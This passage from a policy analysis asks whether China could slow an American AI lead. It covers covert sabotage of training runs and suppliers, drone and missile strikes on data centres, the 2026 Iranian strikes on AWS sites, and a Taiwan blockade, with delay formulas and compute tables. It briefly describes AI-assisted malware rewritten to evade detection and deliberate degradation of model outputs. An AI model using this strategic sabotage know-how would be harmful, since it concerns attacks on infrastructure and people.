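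| Target or route | Possible effect on American work | Would the victim notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | A model turns out worse than its developers expected | Perhaps not, because results vary anyway |
| Insiders | Staff who act from conviction, for money or under threat can reach data and weights | Only if checks on staff are good |
| Suppliers | Compromised parts allow spying or later failures, and damage to chip factories delays new hardware | Perhaps not until a part fails |
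| Power and cooling | Computing stops until engineers repair the equipment | Almost at once |

Harris and Harris worry most about suppliers and insiders. American data centres still contain important Chinese components, and moving their production to the US would take years. Many researchers at American developers are Chinese nationals, and Beijing is known to pressure people with family or money in China, including US citizens. Excluding those researchers would protect some secrets, but American developers would lose much of their talent.

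### Hidden faults and visible failures

A cooling failure is easy to notice, so the victim can begin repairs the same day. A hidden fault in a training run can waste much more time, because engineers may blame an unlucky run or a bad idea. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training results are hard to predict even without interference, which makes sabotage harder to detect.

Secrecy also has drawbacks for the saboteur. An unnoticed fault can hold back a US project, but it can't serve as a threat that persuades Washington to slow down. Without spies inside the project, Beijing would also find it hard to tell whether the sabotage had worked. And even if the developers find the fault late, they may still have time to repeat the training run.

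American developers also compete with one another, so damage to one does not stop the rest. Suppose three of them are about equally close to the frontier, and a hidden fault spoils a three-month training run at one. If its engineers need another month to find the cause, that company loses four months, but the United States loses almost nothing because the other two carry on.

To delay the whole country, China would have to damage all three. If each operation had a 70% chance of working unnoticed, and the chances were independent, there would be only a 34% chance that all three worked. Even then, the delay would be four months, which is less than Delaney's six-month threshold. A second round would be harder because the companies would know what to look for. Sabotage would be easier if the US government merged its developers into one national project, because a single fault could then delay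 the whole project.

The NSA, CISA and FBI already recommend a mild form of hidden degradation against Chinese developers. They advise American developers who suspect distillation to subtly alter their models' answers, so that the copied data is less useful. They also report that Chinese developers test the answers they collect for such tampering. This suggests that a careful developer can look for hidden damage, though checking a set of answers is much easier than checking a whole training run.

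### Volt Typhoon and the power grid

In February 2024, CISA, the NSA and the FBI reported that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, had broken into networks at American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some for at least five years. The agencies judged with high confidence that the hackers were preparing to disrupt physical equipment, citing targets and behaviour that did not fit ordinary spying.

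Beijing denies responsibility. But the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had hinted at a private meeting in Geneva that China was responsible, in remarks that the Americans present took as a warning over Taiwan. The agencies likewise expected China to use the access in a military crisis, and they did not link the access to AI.

China could still use the same kind of access against data centres, which need a great deal of electricity and often water, but it is poorly suited to that purpose. Many data centres have batteries and generators, and developers save their progress during training so they can resume after an interruption. An attack on a regional grid would also cut off homes and hospitals, which would make it look like an act of war. Once China had used some of its access, American engineers would search for the rest, so Beijing would be giving up a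 weapon it may want for a war over Taiwan.

### Blame and the law

The main attraction of covert sabotage is that it can be denied, and AI may make denial easier. Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced AI to imitate the coding style and habits of another country's hackers. According to Anthropic, investigators can no longer tell much about an attacker from an attack's sophistication, because AI lets individuals do what once took a team. But Anthropic still linked one campaign to Russian intelligence by its methods and choice of targets.

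A wrecked American training run would also have few plausible culprits. Washington would probably suspect China without technical proof, and might do so even if the cause was a software bug. Deniability might therefore not protect China, which could face retaliation even for a failure it didn't cause. Wildeford and Delaney add that the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

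International law forbids very little of this clearly. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, examined cyber sabotage of AI in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*. They wrote about American operations against Chinese training data, but the same rules apply in the other direction. There are two main tests:

- **Use of force.** The UN Charter forbids force except with the target's consent, with the Security Council's authority or in self-defence against an armed attack. Corn and Jensen think that corrupting training data would probably not count as force. Many lawyers say that Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, did count, though no state has made that claim officially.
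- **Prohibited intervention.** A state may not coerce another in matters that are that state's own to decide. The saboteur's intention matters here. Corrupting data to dictate the other government's policy could break the rule, while a carefully limited operation might not.

The law treats secret methods of sabotage most leniently. An attack on cooling that burned out thousands of chips would be closer to a use of force than a hard-to-detect fault in the data, because it would destroy property. Sabotage that came with a demand to stop would also be easier to classify as unlawful intervention than sabotage that stayed secret.

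China could not easily claim self-defence either. Corn and Jensen conclude that Chinese AI development is extremely unlikely to amount to an armed attack on the United States or an imminent threat of one, and the same reasoning would apply to American development. But if Washington thought it had lost a decisive technology to sabotage, it would probably respond before lawyers agreed on how to classify the act.

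### Would the leader's own AI protect it?

The cases from 2026 suggest that AI currently helps attackers a great deal. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents tested its malware against security products and rewrote it until the products no longer detected it. Each new detection method used to give defenders time, but this group could cancel that gain automatically. In another case, criminals went from one stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

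But these cases come from a company that looks for misuse, so they include successful attacks but not the ones that AI-assisted defenders prevented. The attackers used Anthropic's ordinary models, and Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its more capable Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. An American developer can also use its best model to search its own systems for weaknesses before anyone outside the company has one as good.

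AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in hacking skill, which suggests roughly how long that advantage lasts. Such a head start would help a developer that repaired its own software within weeks, but not a power company that replaces its control equipment every twenty years. AISI's tests score models on breaking into systems, not on defending them, so they cannot show whether attackers or defenders gain more overall.

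America's AI will probably protect model weights and training software better than it protects suppliers and utilities. It would also do less against a trusted employee who misuses legitimate access, though it could help spot unusual behaviour. If the American lead grew to years, its software defences might become very strong, and China would have more reason to act before that happened.

### The trade-off in security

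Better security would help the United States keep its lead, but it could also make China more desperate. Beijing has a reason to hold back as long as it can hope to keep up by copying American models, and its spies can give it some idea of how close American projects are to something dangerous. If China could neither copy nor observe American work, it would have to plan for the worst and would have few options besides force.

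Some supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction therefore want both countries to stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an understanding that neither side will harden its largest data centres, because even rumours of such work could alarm the other. In the reply to Wildeford and Delaney, the theory's defender listed projects that are "harder to surveil or steal weights from" among the developments that could upset the balance.

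Harris and Harris draw the opposite conclusion and want American developers to lock down at once. National security professionals described to them a sequence in which China waits until an American company is close to superintelligence, steals what it needs, secretly sabotages the company and has Chinese firms finish the work. This order makes sense because sabotage would slow China's own progress as long as it depends on copying American models. Sabotage would help China only after it had stolen a model good enough for it to continue alone, and even then it would have to finish with far fewer chips.

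This scenario seriously weakens the argument that theft keeps the peace. Weak security might reassure Beijing for years, then let it overtake the United States at the most dangerous moment. If China can steal the weights, so can other capable states, and perhaps criminals, who would have no reason to keep the safeguards.

The United States could allow one kind of access without the other. It could guard its weights closely and still let China learn roughly what its models can do and where the largest training runs take place. Beijing would then lose the shortcut of stealing weights. Whether the remaining access would be enough for it depends on how far behind it expected to fall.

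Moving from weak to strong security may be riskier than staying with either. Harris and Harris estimate that many of the necessary measures would take months or years. China would see at least some of the work, which would give it a reason to steal whatever it could before the measures took effect. A sudden lockdown late in the race would be worse, because Beijing could read it as a sign that the Americans were about to succeed.

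## Could China attack data centres by force?

If better security shut China out of American AI projects, Beijing could still attack the data centres themselves. They are huge and hard to hide, and satellite images would show whether a strike had worked, whereas a saboteur can rarely tell whether a hidden fault has. Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, but those were a short flight from Iran, while most American AI chips are across the Pacific from China.

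### Reaching the US mainland

A data centre in Tennessee is more than 10,000 kilometres from China. China built most of its conventional missiles for targets in the western Pacific, such as Taiwan and the American bases on Guam. To reach the whole United States, it would need intercontinental missiles, such as the DF-41 and DF-5B that Delaney mentions, but China built those to carry nuclear warheads.

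China could put conventional explosives on such a missile, but Washington couldn't reliably tell that it had. Satellites would detect the heat of the launch within about a minute, and radar would later track the missile's path, but neither can show what is inside the warhead. The flight takes about half an hour, so a president who wanted to launch America's land-based nuclear missiles before the Chinese missiles arrived would have only minutes to decide. Beijing could announce that the warheads were conventional, but that would give away the surprise, and Washington might not believe it.

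Congress has worried about the same problem with American weapons. In 2006 the Bush administration proposed putting conventional warheads on some Trident submarine missiles. Congress refused most of the money, largely because Russia might mistake a launch for a nuclear attack.

A larger attack would be easier to misread. Washington might take one missile for an accident or a warning, but dozens heading for the middle of the country would look like the start of a nuclear war. Each missile that China converted to carry a conventional warhead would also leave it with one fewer to deter an American nuclear attack.

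Smuggled drones would avoid the confusion over warheads. In June 2025 Ukraine hid drones in lorries and launched them at air bases deep inside Russia, and China could try the same near American data centres. Small drones carry little explosive, but they could wreck transformers and cooling equipment. A large-scale attack would be difficult, because China would have to prepare strikes on many sites at once without the FBI discovering any of them, and the remaining sites would be on alert after the first wave.

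The two most severe options in Delaney's ranking are nuclear. A "tactical" nuclear weapon is designed for battlefield use, but striking Tennessee with one would still be a nuclear attack on the United States.

A nuclear explosion high above the country would cause damage through an electromagnetic pulse. Gamma rays from the bomb knock electrons out of air molecules, and the Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, producing a burst of radio energy strong enough to damage circuits. A slower part of the pulse drives currents through long power lines and can burn out transformers. In 1962, an American test 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away.

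Delaney's review argues that the United States probably could not intercept every missile if China fired several. But the extent of the damage from an electromagnetic pulse is uncertain, because nobody has tested such a pulse on a modern power grid.

Exploding the bombs above the atmosphere would make little difference to Washington. American commanders would see missiles coming without knowing where they would explode, and their nuclear-armed submarines would survive the pulse. A long national blackout would also kill many people by stopping water pumps and hospital equipment. China would have broken its 1964 promise never to use nuclear weapons first. This option could delay American AI the most, but it would start a nuclear war, which Beijing would want to avoid.

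### What Iran's drones did in the Gulf

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. The next day, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain. According to the Uptime Institute, an industry body, this was the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider (Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*). Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the US military (Haranas 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

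The drones seem to have destroyed few computers. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* summarises an internal AWS document that Business Insider obtained. At the worst-hit site, 14 racks (cabinets of servers) were out of action and five more were affected. The building fared worse, with structural damage, a cooling failure and leaks from the water used to fight the fire. The document describes the hit on the second Emirati site as indirect, although AWS said publicly that drones had struck both.

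AWS had planned for breakdowns but not for military attack. It divides each region into at least three zones, within 100 kilometres of one another, so that one can take over when another fails. The drones knocked out two of the three Emirati zones at once. Halverson's *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers highlight tech’s exposure* reports that the third kept running but struggled with the extra traffic. Banking apps and company software in the region stopped working, but customers elsewhere noticed little. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) notes that the sites' guards, fences and cameras were meant to keep out intruders.

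Repairs have gone badly. Drones disrupted the Bahrain region again on 24 March, and a second AWS site there was damaged in April. In September, The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reported that more than 130 services were still disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain. AWS had restored only five in each place. That month, AWS gave up trying to recover data that customers had stored only in one of the Emirati zones, or had not moved out of Bahrain before the region went offline. It has promised its next Bahrain update in early 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026).

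Customers who moved quickly did much better. The ride-hailing and delivery company Careem shifted its systems to another region overnight and announced full service the next day. The Emirati government, which is usually strict about keeping data in the country, let some organisations move theirs abroad.

Iran then threatened further attacks. In late March the Revolutionary Guards listed 18 technology companies they might target. In April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of Stargate UAE, an AI data centre under construction near Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate. In The Wall Street Journal, Doug Madory, an internet analyst, compared data centres to ships in the Strait of Hormuz: "if you hit two, you scare the others off".

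So far the threat has had only a modest effect. Consultants told EnterpriseAM that work had continued on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf, though some boards had become more cautious about new ones. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had still not signed its lease. Companies now keep addresses secret where they can. The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026) quotes an Oracle executive who would not say where all of his company's new sites are.

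The length of the outage is encouraging for China, because a few cheap drones shut down expensive buildings for more than half a year. But AWS had to make repairs in a war zone, amid further attacks and with the Strait of Hormuz closed for part of the time. Engineers in Tennessee would probably work faster after a single strike. The attack also had no visible effect on frontier AI. Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, so losing a few cloud sites made little difference to its total capacity.

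The episode is also weak evidence of how the United States would respond to a peacetime attack on data centres, because it was already bombing Iran.

### Data centres abroad and undersea cables

American companies also have data centres in Asia, some within range of China's conventional missiles. An attack there would be less likely to be mistaken for a nuclear strike on the United States. It would still draw other countries into the conflict, and an attack in Japan would hit an ally that the United States has promised to defend.

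China would gain little by attacking data centres in third countries. Epoch AI estimates that only about 18% of the world's AI compute is outside the United States and China. Even if American companies controlled all of it, it would make up only a fifth of their compute. China might also hit machines that its own companies use, since Chinese developers rent computing power in foreign data centres.

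Undersea cables are easier to reach than data centres, and an attack on them is easier to deny. Ships' anchors and fishing gear break them regularly, so a deliberate cut can pass for an accident. In February 2023 two cables to Taiwan's Matsu islands broke within a week, and the islanders had poor connections for almost two months. Taiwanese officials blamed Chinese ships but could not show that the crews had acted on purpose.

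Cutting the Pacific cables would barely slow AI development in the US. The chips in a training run exchange data within one site, or between American sites over land, so the run would continue if every cable failed. Foreign customers would lose access to American models and developers would lose some revenue, but developers might use the chips that had served those customers for research.

### How much time destruction buys

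Destroying compute sets a country back to the amount it had at some earlier date. If compute doubles every *T* months and an attacker destroys a share *f* of it, the delay is roughly

**delay = *T* × log₂(1 / (1 − *f*))**

The logarithm is the number of doublings the country has to repeat, which is one if it loses half of its compute and two if it loses three-quarters. If compute grows fivefold each year, about as fast as it has grown in the largest training runs, *T* is about 5.2 months. National stocks of chips may grow more slowly, so the table also shows threefold growth, for which *T* is about 7.6 months.

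| Share of compute destroyed | Delay if compute grows 5x a year | Delay if compute grows 3x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (upper estimate for the largest single site) | 0.6 months | 0.9 months |
| 20% (upper estimate for everything American companies have abroad) | 1.7 months | 2.4 months |
| 50% | 5.2 months | 7.6 months |
| 75% | 10.3 months | 15.1 months |
| 90% | 17.2 months | 25.2 months |

The figure for the largest site is a rough calculation from Epoch AI's numbers. Colossus 2 in Tennessee has the computing power of about 1.2 million H100 chips. China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, if the 660,000 smuggled ones were a third of its total. The United States has about seven times as much, or roughly 14 million. Colossus 2 would be about 8% of that, though its true share is smaller because the national total has grown since. Destroying Colossus 2, the largest AI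 data centre in the world, would gain China less than a month.

To reach Delaney's threshold of a six-month delay, China would have to destroy 55% of American compute if compute grows fivefold a year, or 42% if it grows threefold. Even if every American site held 8% of the total, as the largest does, destroying 55% would take seven successful strikes. The other sites are smaller, so China would probably have to hit dozens. An attack on that scale would also be the hardest to distinguish from a nuclear one.

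### What the formula leaves out

The biggest omission is that chip factories would keep working. The formula is correct only if the attack cuts future deliveries by the same proportion as the existing stock. Suppose instead that China destroys 90% of American compute, but new chips arrive on schedule and the United States has somewhere to install them. If compute had been growing fivefold a year, it would return to its pre-attack level in about five months, not the 17 the formula gives. After a year, the United States would be only about a month and a half behind where it would have been, because most of the chips it then owned would have arrived after the attack. China could slow this recovery by also attacking the factories in Taiwan that make the chips.

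Finding somewhere to install the chips could be harder than getting them. Large transformers are in short supply, so a destroyed substation might keep a site closed long after new chips were ready. The delay would probably fall between the two calculations and would depend heavily on whether China hit power equipment that the United States could not replace quickly.

The US government could also redirect the surviving compute to the leading developer's research. Suppose that developer has a quarter of American compute and uses half of that, an eighth of the national total, for research. If China destroyed half of all American compute, the government could give the developer 90% of the remainder for research alone. The developer's researchers would then have 45% of the original national total, more than three times as much as before the attack.

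Even if China destroyed 90% of the compute, the same order would leave the research project with almost three-quarters of the compute it had before the attack. Other developers would have to stop work, and millions of people would lose AI services. An American government could hardly take over so much private property in peacetime, but most of the objections would disappear after a missile attack on American soil.

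The models would probably survive an attack. A developer can keep copies of its model weights in several distant places, and the AWS customers who lost data were those with no copy outside the damaged Emirati zone or the Bahrain region. Researchers would still know how they built the models and could keep looking for methods that need less compute.

War would change priorities in ways that are hard to predict. Private investors might refuse to fund new data centres that China could also bomb, and the armed forces would compete with developers for electricity and engineers. But Congress might also spend far more on AI than any company could, especially if the attack convinced it that AI would decide the war. China could delay American AI for much longer by bombing new data centres as they opened, but it would then have to sustain a war against the US mainland.

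An attack would also harm China's own AI projects, because the United States could strike Chinese data centres in return. The United States has more long-range aircraft than China and would have far fewer sites to hit. If each country lost half of its compute, the United States would still have about seven times as much as China. An attack would help China close the gap only if its own data centres survived, or if both governments agreed to stop afterwards.

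Bombing therefore looks like it could delay American AI but probably not prevent it. A delay of a few months could still matter if China were close behind, but then China would have less reason to fear the American lead.

### Hardening, burial and dispersal

The United Arab Emirates is already changing its plans because of the Iranian attacks. Its largest AI project was going to be a single 26-square-kilometre campus using 5 gigawatts of power. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) describes a likely new design that would spread most of the project across the country. Officials are also considering interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and extra power and cooling equipment. Some buildings may go underground, and the most sensitive data may be stored inside mountains. The plan was not final in September. G42, the Emirati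 company in charge, said work was going ahead as planned but that it was continuously reviewing the details for security and resilience.

The cheaper measures work against drones but would not stop a ballistic missile. Jammers can disrupt a drone's flight path, and nets can catch it before it hits the building. Burying a data centre protects its chips against much heavier weapons, but transformers and cooling equipment usually remain near the surface because power has to come in and heat has to get out. An attacker could still try to shut down the chips by hitting that equipment.

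Spreading data centres across more sites forces the attacker to find and hit more targets. If the UAE split 5 gigawatts of capacity into 25 sites of 200 megawatts, each as large as the first stage of Stargate UAE, losing one would remove 4% of the capacity. But the owner would have to guard all 25 sites and connect them with fibre, which is also open to attack. Training one model across distant sites is also harder than training it in one building, because the chips must constantly exchange results.

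Protection costs money that commercial developers would rather spend on chips. The Wall Street Journal puts the cost of an AI data centre at $50 billion or more per gigawatt, even without special defences. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told EnterpriseAM that hardening is possible but makes the economics of building in the Gulf much less certain. Before the war, he had already opposed putting AI data centres there, so he has a position to defend, but the same trade-off applies anywhere. A government that believed its survival depended on AI would care much less about profit.

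One reason attacks might fail, according to Delaney, is that the United States might keep developing AI in hardened underground sites or by spreading training across many locations. But these preparations would be slow and expensive, and China might catch up in the meantime. They would also have to start years before an attack, when the danger seemed remote to most of the people paying for them. Delaney still expects that a determined China could disrupt American AI somewhat effectively, even without nuclear weapons.

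Delaney lists policies for people who want sabotage to remain a credible threat. One is to build data centres in remote places, away from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a larger war. Stargate UAE, by contrast, is near Al Dhafra Air Base, according to Reuters' sources. The base hosts American troops, and Iran attacked it during the war.

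### How each side would read an attack

Americans have discussed the same kind of strike against China. In its August 2026 report, CNAS advised Washington to rehearse an intervention against a Chinese AGI project. At an online event about the report, its lead author Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, included military strikes on Chinese data centres among the extreme measures that Washington should prepare for. He said that American agencies should start working out what intelligence would justify them, but warned that bombing would cross a threshold that the two countries had never crossed. This was a proposal to study strikes, and the US government has not adopted it as policy.

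Chinese state media still treated it as a threat. A commentary in Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It stressed that both countries have nuclear weapons and said the meaning of strikes on Chinese data centres "needs no elaboration". It also noted that Kurt Campbell, a co-founder of CNAS, later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House, and suggested that the idea could enter government policy.

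Global Times often uses harsher language than Chinese diplomats do, so the commentary is weak evidence of what Beijing would do after an attack. It is better evidence of how a strike would look to the country it hit. Even if the attacker intended a limited operation against a few computing sites, that country would see missiles landing on its territory and would have to guess what came next.

Washington would probably interpret a Chinese strike the same way. American data centres run banks, hospitals and government departments as well as AI projects, and Delaney notes that these ties to economic and military power could make an attack seem more aggressive than China intended. Beijing could say it wanted only to stop superintelligence, but an American president might not believe a government that had just bombed the United States.

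That makes a strike in peacetime very unlikely. An attack on American AI infrastructure would be less far-fetched if the two countries were already at war, and Delaney names fighting over Taiwan as such a case.

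## What would a blockade of Taiwan do to the US lead?

A conflict over Taiwan could hurt American AI even if no missile reached the United States, because factories on the island make most of the AI chips in American data centres. Taiwan is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese coast, so China could cut off the chips with coastguard ships, or with missiles that nobody would mistake for a nuclear attack on the American mainland.

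### How much of the supply depends on Taiwan

Estimates of Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking range from about 60% to 90%, mainly because they count different chips. *If China Attacks Taiwan* (Glaser, Greitens and colleagues, 2025) puts Taiwan at about 60% of the world's leading-edge capacity, which includes chips from the 7-nanometre generation onwards. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* counts only the most advanced processors and puts the share at about 90%. The higher figure is more relevant here because frontier AI chips use the newest manufacturing processes. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes these chips for Nvidia and its main rivals.

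TSMC is also expanding in Arizona, where its first factory is in mass production and its second should follow in the third quarter of 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in December 2026 that less than 2% of the cutting-edge chips Americans use had been made in America, as Mint's *‘No more wafers’* reports. The Trump administration wants domestic factories to meet 40% of American demand by the end of its term. Taiwan has called moving 40% of its chip capacity to the United States "impossible".

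In a blockade, Arizona could supply even less than 2%, because chips made there are flown to Taiwan to be finished. An AI processor is useless until a packaging plant joins it to its high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC does all its advanced packaging in Asia. Wccftech reports that TSMC's own packaging plant in Arizona should be complete by the end of the decade. The packaging company Amkor may be able to package chips in Arizona sooner, under a ten-year agreement with TSMC (Joseph Chen, 2026, *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*).

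Intel and Samsung can also make leading-edge chips, but a customer would have to redesign a TSMC chip for their factories, which usually takes more than a year. If a blockade began at the end of 2026, American production could replace almost none of the lost AI chips for many months.

### From customs checks to destroyed factories

| Chinese action | Effect on chip output | Who would get the blame |
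|---|---|---|
| Customs inspections or "quarantine" | Small if it lasts a few weeks | Disputed, because Beijing would call it law enforcement |
| Full air and sea blockade | Exports stop at once, and production stops as fuel runs out | Mostly China |
| Invasion | Production stops, and the factories may suffer damage | China |
| Destruction of the factories | Output disappears for years | Unclear if it happens during a battle |

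**Quarantine.** Beijing could announce that all traffic to and from Taiwan must pass Chinese customs. Bloomberg Economics (2026) says China might stop only selected ships, and might make planes declare their cargo or land in China for inspection. In principle, customs officials could let most goods through and hold back AI hardware bound for the United States. Glaser and colleagues compare the disruption from a short quarantine to that from a typhoon, because businesses hold enough chips to last several weeks. They also expect countries to disagree about who started the crisis. That matters to Beijing because sanctions would do much less damage if other countries refused to join.

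Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel. Gas generates 48% of its electricity and coal 38%. *Lights Out?* (Cancian 2025) describes 26 war games that CSIS, a Washington think tank, ran on a Chinese blockade. Taiwan's gas ran out after about ten days in every scenario, and without new deliveries its coal lasted seven weeks. According to Defense News (2025), CSIS found that electricity might fall to 20% of normal, at which point all manufacturing would stop. Taiwan could give chip factories priority over homes, but it still couldn't ship the finished chips. After the blockade ended, idle factories might need months to start exporting again.

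A blockade could also turn into a larger war. CSIS let the players escalate freely in five of the games, and in two of them American missiles hit the Chinese mainland.

**Invasion.** Many of Taiwan's military targets are close to its chip factories, so even accurate missiles could damage the factories. They could also lose power, and engineers might refuse to go to work. Beijing would have little chance of avoiding blame, especially if it began by attacking American forces in Japan and Guam, as in Glaser and colleagues' invasion scenario.

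Taiwan's chip factories would take years to replace if they were destroyed. TSMC broke ground in Arizona in 2021, and its first plant there was still increasing production in July 2026, as Monica Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*. China could destroy the Taiwanese plants with the conventional missiles it already has, and this would slow American AI more than any attack it could plausibly make on data centres in the United States. But it would also ruin the main industry of an island that Beijing claims as its own. If the factories were destroyed during an invasion, China would not be the only suspect, because some American analysts have suggested wrecking them to keep them out of Chinese hands.

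### Why the effect builds slowly

A country's stock of compute is the chips it already has, and its flow is the new chips that arrive each month. Missile strikes on data centres would reduce the stock. A blockade of Taiwan would stop most of the flow but leave every installed chip running, so American developers would notice no effect on the first day.

The table below follows both stocks through a year-long blockade. One unit is the compute China has at the start. The calculation makes five assumptions:

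1. The United States starts with seven units, in line with Epoch AI's estimates.
2. Without a blockade, American compute would triple in a year. This is the slower of the two growth rates in the earlier calculation for missile strikes.
3. Chips already outside Taiwan keep American deliveries at their normal level for one month. After that, nothing arrives.
4. China loses its imported and smuggled chips, because TSMC makes most of those too. Its own factories add 0.1 units a month.
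5. No chips wear out, and nobody attacks a data centre.

The fourth assumption, that Chinese factories produce 1.2 units a year, is generous to China. That is about 9% of what the United States would have added without a blockade, while Huawei's current output is less than half that percentage of Nvidia's.

| Month | US without a blockade | US with a blockade | China with a blockade | US advantage with a blockade |
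|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 7.0 times |
| 1 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 1.1 | 7.0 times |
| 2 | 8.4 | 7.7 | 1.2 | 6.4 times |
| 3 | 9.2 | 7.7 | 1.3 | 5.9 times |
| 4 | 10.1 | 7.7 | 1.4 | 5.5 times |
| 5 | 11.1 | 7.7 | 1.5 | 5.1 times |
| 6 | 12.1 | 7.7 | 1.6 | 4.8 times |
| 9 | 16.0 | 7.7 | 1.9 | 4.0 times |
| 12 | 21.0 | 7.7 | 2.2 | 3.5 times |

After a year of a blockade, the United States would have little more than a third of the compute it had expected. Its advantage over China would have halved, but it would still have three and a half times as much compute as China. China would need about five and a half years to catch up at a constant rate of production, or a little over two and a half if its output doubled every year.

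Each month of blockade after the first sets American compute back by about a month. China would therefore have to keep up the blockade for seven months to reach Delaney's threshold of a six-month delay, though the slow restart of the factories would add to the delay. Frontier research would be delayed less if developers moved chips from serving customers to research, as they could after a missile strike.

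The result depends heavily on the third assumption. If factories outside Taiwan could supply a tenth of the chips the United States would normally have added, they would make more than China's entire assumed output. American packaging plants would therefore considerably reduce the effect of a blockade, even if Taiwan still made most of the world's advanced chips.

Timing is a bigger problem for Beijing. American developers could automate AI research on the chips they already had, so a blockade that began once the lead was obvious would take months to have much effect. To be useful, the blockade would have to begin a year or more earlier, when Beijing would be far less sure it needed one.

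### What China would lose

Bloomberg Economics has modelled how a blockade of Taiwan, and a war between the United States and China, would each change each economy's output in the first year.

| Scenario | China | United States | Taiwan | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade lasting a year | −8.9% | −3.2% | −12.5% | −5.3% |
| US-China war lasting a year | −11% | −6.6% | −40% | −9.6% |

Estimates suggest that a blockade would reduce China's output by nearly three times as large a share as US output. They rest on strong assumptions, such as that factories which use chips would cut production in line with the shortage. The US estimate may also be too low. It leaves out the ban on mineral exports that China would probably impose in a war, and Bloomberg Economics warns that US share prices and investment depend heavily on optimism about AI.

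China's losses would come through several channels:

- **Imports.** China buys large amounts of food, energy and minerals from abroad, mostly by sea. A war would close some of those routes, and a falling currency would make the remaining imports more expensive.
- **Exports.** Sales abroad equal about 20% of China's GDP and support around 13% of its jobs. With its property market in a slump, China has few other sources of growth.
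- **Finance.** China has $3.1 trillion of assets overseas that other governments could freeze or seize. Investors would also try to leave. After Russia invaded Ukraine, foreign investment in Chinese shares and bonds went from a net inflow of $51 billion a year to an outflow of $289 billion, though rising American interest rates were partly responsible.

Glaser and colleagues expect a quarantine of a few weeks to cost far less at first, since few companies would close their Chinese factories that quickly. The lasting damage would come afterwards, as firms moved production to countries where they saw less risk of war.

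China's dependence on exports gives Beijing a strong reason to end a limited operation quickly. A short blockade might suit a government that wanted a political concession from Taipei, because Taiwan would run short of gas within days. But slowing American AI would take many months, and a longer blockade would give Washington more time to organise convoys and sanctions.

China's AI industry has less to lose from a blockade than the rest of its economy, because American rules already limit its access to TSMC. Reuters reported that TSMC began suspending some advanced orders from Chinese customers without American licences in November 2026. Taiwan also plans to make it a crime to send restricted AI hardware to China, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*. Chinese developers would lose less in a blockade as these channels close.

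### Would an AI lead make war over Taiwan more likely?

The case for preventive action against an American lead also applies to Taiwan, which Hendrycks and colleagues identify as a weak point in the supply of AI chips. If Chinese leaders thought that American AI would soon make it impossible to take the island, they might act before then. The new factories in Arizona could add to the pressure to move early, because a blockade will do less harm to American AI once the United States can make and package its own chips.

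The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* takes the opposite view, that the AI race has raised Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing. The Communist Party wanted Taiwan long before large language models existed, and Xi has tied his legacy to unification. Chinese regulators are considering whether to stop companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from having advanced chips made at TSMC, which would be odd if Beijing hoped to capture TSMC's factories.

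That last point is good evidence against a war to seize the factories, but much weaker evidence against a blockade to stop them supplying the United States. China would lose less by shutting them down if its own companies no longer used them.

Still, most of what is known about Beijing's motives suggests that Taiwan's political status matters more to it than AI. Bloomberg Economics and Glaser et al. both think China would be most likely to attack if it believed Taiwan was about to separate permanently, and neither names AI as a trigger. Bloomberg Economics gives a low probability to both war and a full blockade over the next five years, and considers a further rise in tension the most likely outcome.

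AI seems more likely to affect the timing of a Chinese move than to cause one. If Beijing were already close to acting over Taiwan, the damage to American AI would be an extra benefit, and Beijing might act sooner because it feared an American lead. If the island's status were not in dispute, China would be risking a war and close to a tenth of its economic output to delay American AI, without being sure of success.

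A blockade would also be a confusing way to demand restraint in AI. Washington would assume that Beijing wanted the island and would concentrate on breaking the blockade. To make the demand clear, Beijing would have to offer openly to lift the blockade if American developers slowed down, which would suggest to Taiwan that its future was open to bargaining.

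## Would threats of sabotage make the US slow down?

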